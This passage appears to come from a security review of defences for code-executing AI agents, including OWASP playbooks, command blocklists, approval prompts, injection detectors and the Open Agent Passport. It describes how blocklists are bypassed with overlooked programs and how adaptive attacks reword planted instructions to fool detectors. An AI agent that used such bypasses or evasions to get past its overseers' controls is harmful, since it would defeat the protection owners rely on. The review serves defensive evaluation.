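OWASP's threat guide arranges its advice in six playbooks, each with proactive, reactive and detective steps. Playbook 3 is the most relevant to agents that execute code. It covers tool misuse, privilege compromise, unexpected code execution, resource overload and supply-chain compromise. It recommends isolated containers, limits on processor time and memory, and permissions that last only as long as a tool needs them.

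One playbook covers so many threats that a reader can't easily tell which measure stops which attack. The playbook also lists some measures under the wrong step. It lists automatic suspension of processes that use too much computing power as a detective measure, although this stops the attack, and human verification before privileged code runs as a reactive measure, although this is prevention.

Some of the advice needs adapting for coding agents. OWASP recommends resetting the sandbox after each tool call, but a coding agent's project folder has to survive the reset, so a file planted there would survive too. The playbooks give no figures for how well any measure works, so they are more useful for finding possible defences than for choosing between them.

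MITRE's ATLAS links mitigations to individual techniques, which are narrower than the five classes. In its study of OpenClaw, MITRE broke incidents down into techniques and identified mitigations for them. It also mapped the flow of the attacks to find the techniques that attackers rely on, which it calls chokepoints. A defence at a chokepoint can stop several attacks at once. Narrow links are also much easier to test than a broad claim such as "human approval helps against backdoors". PromptRiskDB's *Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions*, a copy of an ATLAS entry, links human approval to three techniques, and a tester could try each of them.

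OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST and ISO standards and the EU's AI Act. A company that already has to comply with one of these frameworks can use the crosswalk to look up which of its existing controls apply to a risk from agents, and which risks have no matching control.

### A common place to enforce rules

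OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* covers how to enforce a policy but leaves the choice of policy to the owner. It defines hooks, which are points where the harness pauses so that another program can allow, deny or modify the action. According to the launch statement on Business Wire, a hook fires when an agent receives input, calls a tool, moves from planning to execution, stores a memory, runs code or starts another agent.

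Command policies, injection detectors and approval prompts could all use these hooks, so a company could keep the same rules when it changed agents. But the hook for running code fires before the code starts, when its behaviour may be impossible to predict, so isolation still has to limit what the code can do.

Zenity developed the standard and launched it in May 2026, and OWASP announced in September that Zenity had donated it. Futurum Group's *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* describes the project as early-stage and centred on a single vendor. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is a different product also shortened to ACS, so a buyer who sees those initials should ask which one the seller means.

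### Why lists of forbidden commands fail

A list of forbidden commands is the simplest command policy. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) used their program ShellSieve to test lists that developers had written for Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. To test whether a program could reveal a protected file, for example, ShellSieve put a random marker in a file, ran the program in a sandbox and checked whether the marker appeared in the output. Each bypass it reported had therefore worked, but the language model that proposed the bypasses may have missed others.

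The tests covered seven file operations, including reading, copying and deleting. Depending on the operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists meant to block it left at least one other way to do it. Rashidi's review wrongly attributes this range to different kinds of bypass. Each percentage excludes lists that didn't address the operation, so 98.6% is not a share of all 1,709 lists.

The lists that failed to block reading were missing 217 commands on average, and none was missing fewer than 200. The 217 may include several uses of the same program, because another analysis in the paper includes only 144. For changes to a file's permissions, the average was 3, so a list may work for an operation that few programs can perform.

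Chen and Lin found evidence for two causes of gaps in blocklists. Developers overlook less common programs, and they leave out useful programs that can also do harm, because blocking them would interrupt normal work. Anthropic's built-in list for one mode of Claude Code missed a standard text-processing program that can start other programs.

A sandbox rule that makes a key file unreadable avoids this problem because it applies to every program the agent tries. Companies should therefore protect keys with isolation rather than command lists. Chen and Lin did not test network operations, so their study provides no direct evidence on blocking exfiltration.

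### Approval prompts and injection detectors

Commands that are on neither a forbidden nor a permitted list usually go to the developer for approval. Chen and Lin cite a figure from Anthropic that users accept 93% of these requests, and conclude that people approve almost anything without thinking. The figure alone isn't enough to support this, because careful developers would also accept 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. A defender needs to know what share of harmful requests people refuse. Asking for approval less often probably helps, and OWASP's playbook on human oversight recommends automating low-risk approvals and giving reviewers short explanations of the others.

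In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including four injection detectors. To attack the detectors, they had a language model propose variations of a planted instruction. The attack program used the detector's confidence score and verdict to pick the most promising versions, which the model then varied again.

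These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Tests with fixed attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two other defences, which try to keep the model's attention on the user's instructions, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

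Many successful attacks looked like ordinary instructions. One presented deleting a file as a routine part of rescheduling a meeting. A detector strict enough to flag such text would also flag many harmless messages, and combining several detectors didn't solve the problem.

Real attacks would probably succeed less often than those in the tests, because an outsider can rarely see the scores from a company's detector. But only one of the four detectors is proprietary, and attackers could practise on copies of the others. The tests also date from 2025, and newer models resist planted instructions much better, so some text that passes a detector might no longer work on the model. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they block unsophisticated attacks.

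A defence can monitor what an agent does instead of inspecting what it reads. Agent-Sentry, another system in Rashidi's review, compares the agent's actions with those in earlier legitimate runs. On two benchmarks, it stopped 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. The results for detectors are a reason to expect it to stop a smaller share of injections by attackers who know how it works.

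### From 74.6% to zero

The Open Agent Passport is a command policy that lists what an agent may do instead of what it may not. The owner sets permissions and limits, such as a maximum payment, and a program checks every tool call against them before the harness carries it out. The program doesn't use a language model, so an attacker who persuades the agent still has to get past the check.

In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) tested the passport in a public contest where people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making payments. Attackers succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and never under a strict one. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the software.

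This compares two policies, with the passport in use under both. The permissive policy allowed payments to anyone, so the payments behind the 74.6% broke no rule about recipients. The strict policy did not allow the agent to make any payments. The zero confirms that the passport enforced a total ban, but the owner could have got the same result by removing the payment tool. The attackers also chose which level to attempt, so the two groups may have differed.

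A September 2026 retest is more informative. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested 14 models, with and without the passport check, by replaying 4,371 attacks from the contest. At the middle levels, the policy allowed payments only to certain recipients.

| Test | What the policy allowed | Passport check | Payments counted as successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, easiest level | Payments to anyone | On | 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) |
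| Contest, hardest level | No payments | On | 0 of 879 attempts |
| Replay, middle levels | Payments to listed recipients | Off | 140 of 76,842 runs (0.18%) |
| Replay, middle levels | Payments to listed recipients | On | 0 of 69,297 runs |
| Replay, hardest level | No payments | Off | 5,362 of 22,320 runs (24.0%) |
| Replay, hardest level | No payments | On | 0 of 20,109 runs |

The middle levels are the best test because the agent had legitimate payments to make. There, the check lowered the rate of forbidden payments from 0.18% to zero and let 25,370 payments through, so it did not work by blocking everything. The reduction is much smaller than the headline result because the models seldom paid a forbidden recipient even without the check. At the hardest level, the prompt told the model to call the payment tool and said that a guard would intercept the call, so the 24.0% there measures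 obedience to the prompt more than the attackers' skill.

Uchibeke says the result is not evidence about data exfiltration or code execution. A payment rule depends on only a few facts, such as the recipient and the amount. The passport also has rules for shell commands and works with Claude Code and Cursor, but the text of a command may reveal little about its effect, as ShellSieve's bypasses show. Nvidia's security guidance, which Uchibeke cites, warns that an application cannot monitor what happens after it passes control to another program.

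The passport described in the original paper also checks each call separately, so an attacker could combine several permitted calls to do something the owner meant to forbid. The owner also has to write the policy correctly, and Rashidi points out that none of the enforcement mechanisms in his review deals with mistakes in the policy. Listing the approved recipients for a payment agent is much easier than listing every file and command that a bug fix might need.

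### Retries and layers

The formula for repeated escape attempts applies to any defence. If a defence stops 95% of independent attempts, at least one of 20 gets through with probability 1 − 0.95^20, about 64%. An attacker needs 14 attempts for a better than even chance, and these are easy to make on a public project that accepts issue reports from anyone.

Real attempts are rarely independent. A fixed rule always returns the same result for the same request, so repeating a failed attack gains nothing. But an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

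Dependence between trials also affects how strong the evidence is when no attack succeeds. If none succeeds in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate is about 3/n. Treating all 69,297 runs with the passport as independent would give a limit of about 0.004%. But the attacks at the middle levels came from only 790 sessions in the original contest, and two of those sessions produced half of the forbidden payments in the runs without the check. Uchibeke therefore divides 3 by the number of sessions, which gives a limit of 0.38%, nearly 90 times higher.

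The same caution applies to layers of defence, because two defences that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 10% × 10% = 1% only if their failures are independent. In general, the pair's miss rate is the first defence's miss rate multiplied by the share of those missed attacks that the second also misses. The last column of the table again assumes 20 independent attempts.

| Share of the first defence's misses that the second also misses | Attacks that pass both | Chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes both |
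|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent failures) | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 5% | 64% |
| 100% (identical blind spots) | 10% | 88% |

Two detectors trained on similar examples probably miss many of the same attacks, so a second one may add little protection. A detector and a sandbox rule that stops the agent from reading sensitive files are a better combination, because text that gets past the detector doesn't change what the sandbox allows. Both could still fail together if they depended on settings that the agent could change.

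How much protection isolation and access control add to each other is largely guesswork. No paper on isolation or access control in Rashidi's review compares its defence with one of the other kind on the same attacks, or repeats its tests with ShellSieve's bypasses.

### Box-ticking and empty cells

Critics argue that published mappings reward companies for ticking boxes. NHIMG, an industry group, warns that security teams treat ATLAS technique names as if they were monitoring data and report coverage without proving that they could detect the attacks. The matrix of eight defences could be misused in the same way. It has entries in 33 of its 40 cells, so a company with a poor version of every defence could claim more than 80% coverage.

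The passport's own mapping illustrates the problem. Uchibeke reports full coverage of only one of the ten risks in OWASP's Top 10 for agents, and partial coverage of seven. His table also includes Excessive Agency, which belongs to a different OWASP list, and omits unexpected code execution, which is on the agentic list and matters a great deal for coding agents.

Defenders of mappings reply that mappings expose gaps. OWASP's comparison of its agentic Top 10 with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, identified eight areas where the standard may need new or broader requirements, including agent identity and containment while the agent is running. Someone who read only AIUC-1 could easily have missed these gaps. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also say mappings give teams a "shared language", but this benefit is limited when OWASP's own publications put the same incident in different categories.

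A table that matches defences to attack classes can reveal a missing defence before any testing, because its cell will be empty. Since a filled cell shows only that a defence is relevant, a company can avoid false confidence by recording a test result there, with the date, the settings and the agent's version.

A team could test its defences against credential theft by putting a fake key in a developer's home directory, telling the agent to read and send it, and recording which defence stops the attempt and whether anyone receives an alert. If the agent can read the key, isolation isn't protecting it, even if the matrix lists isolation as a defence. The team should repeat the test after each update to the agent, because a new version may have different default settings.
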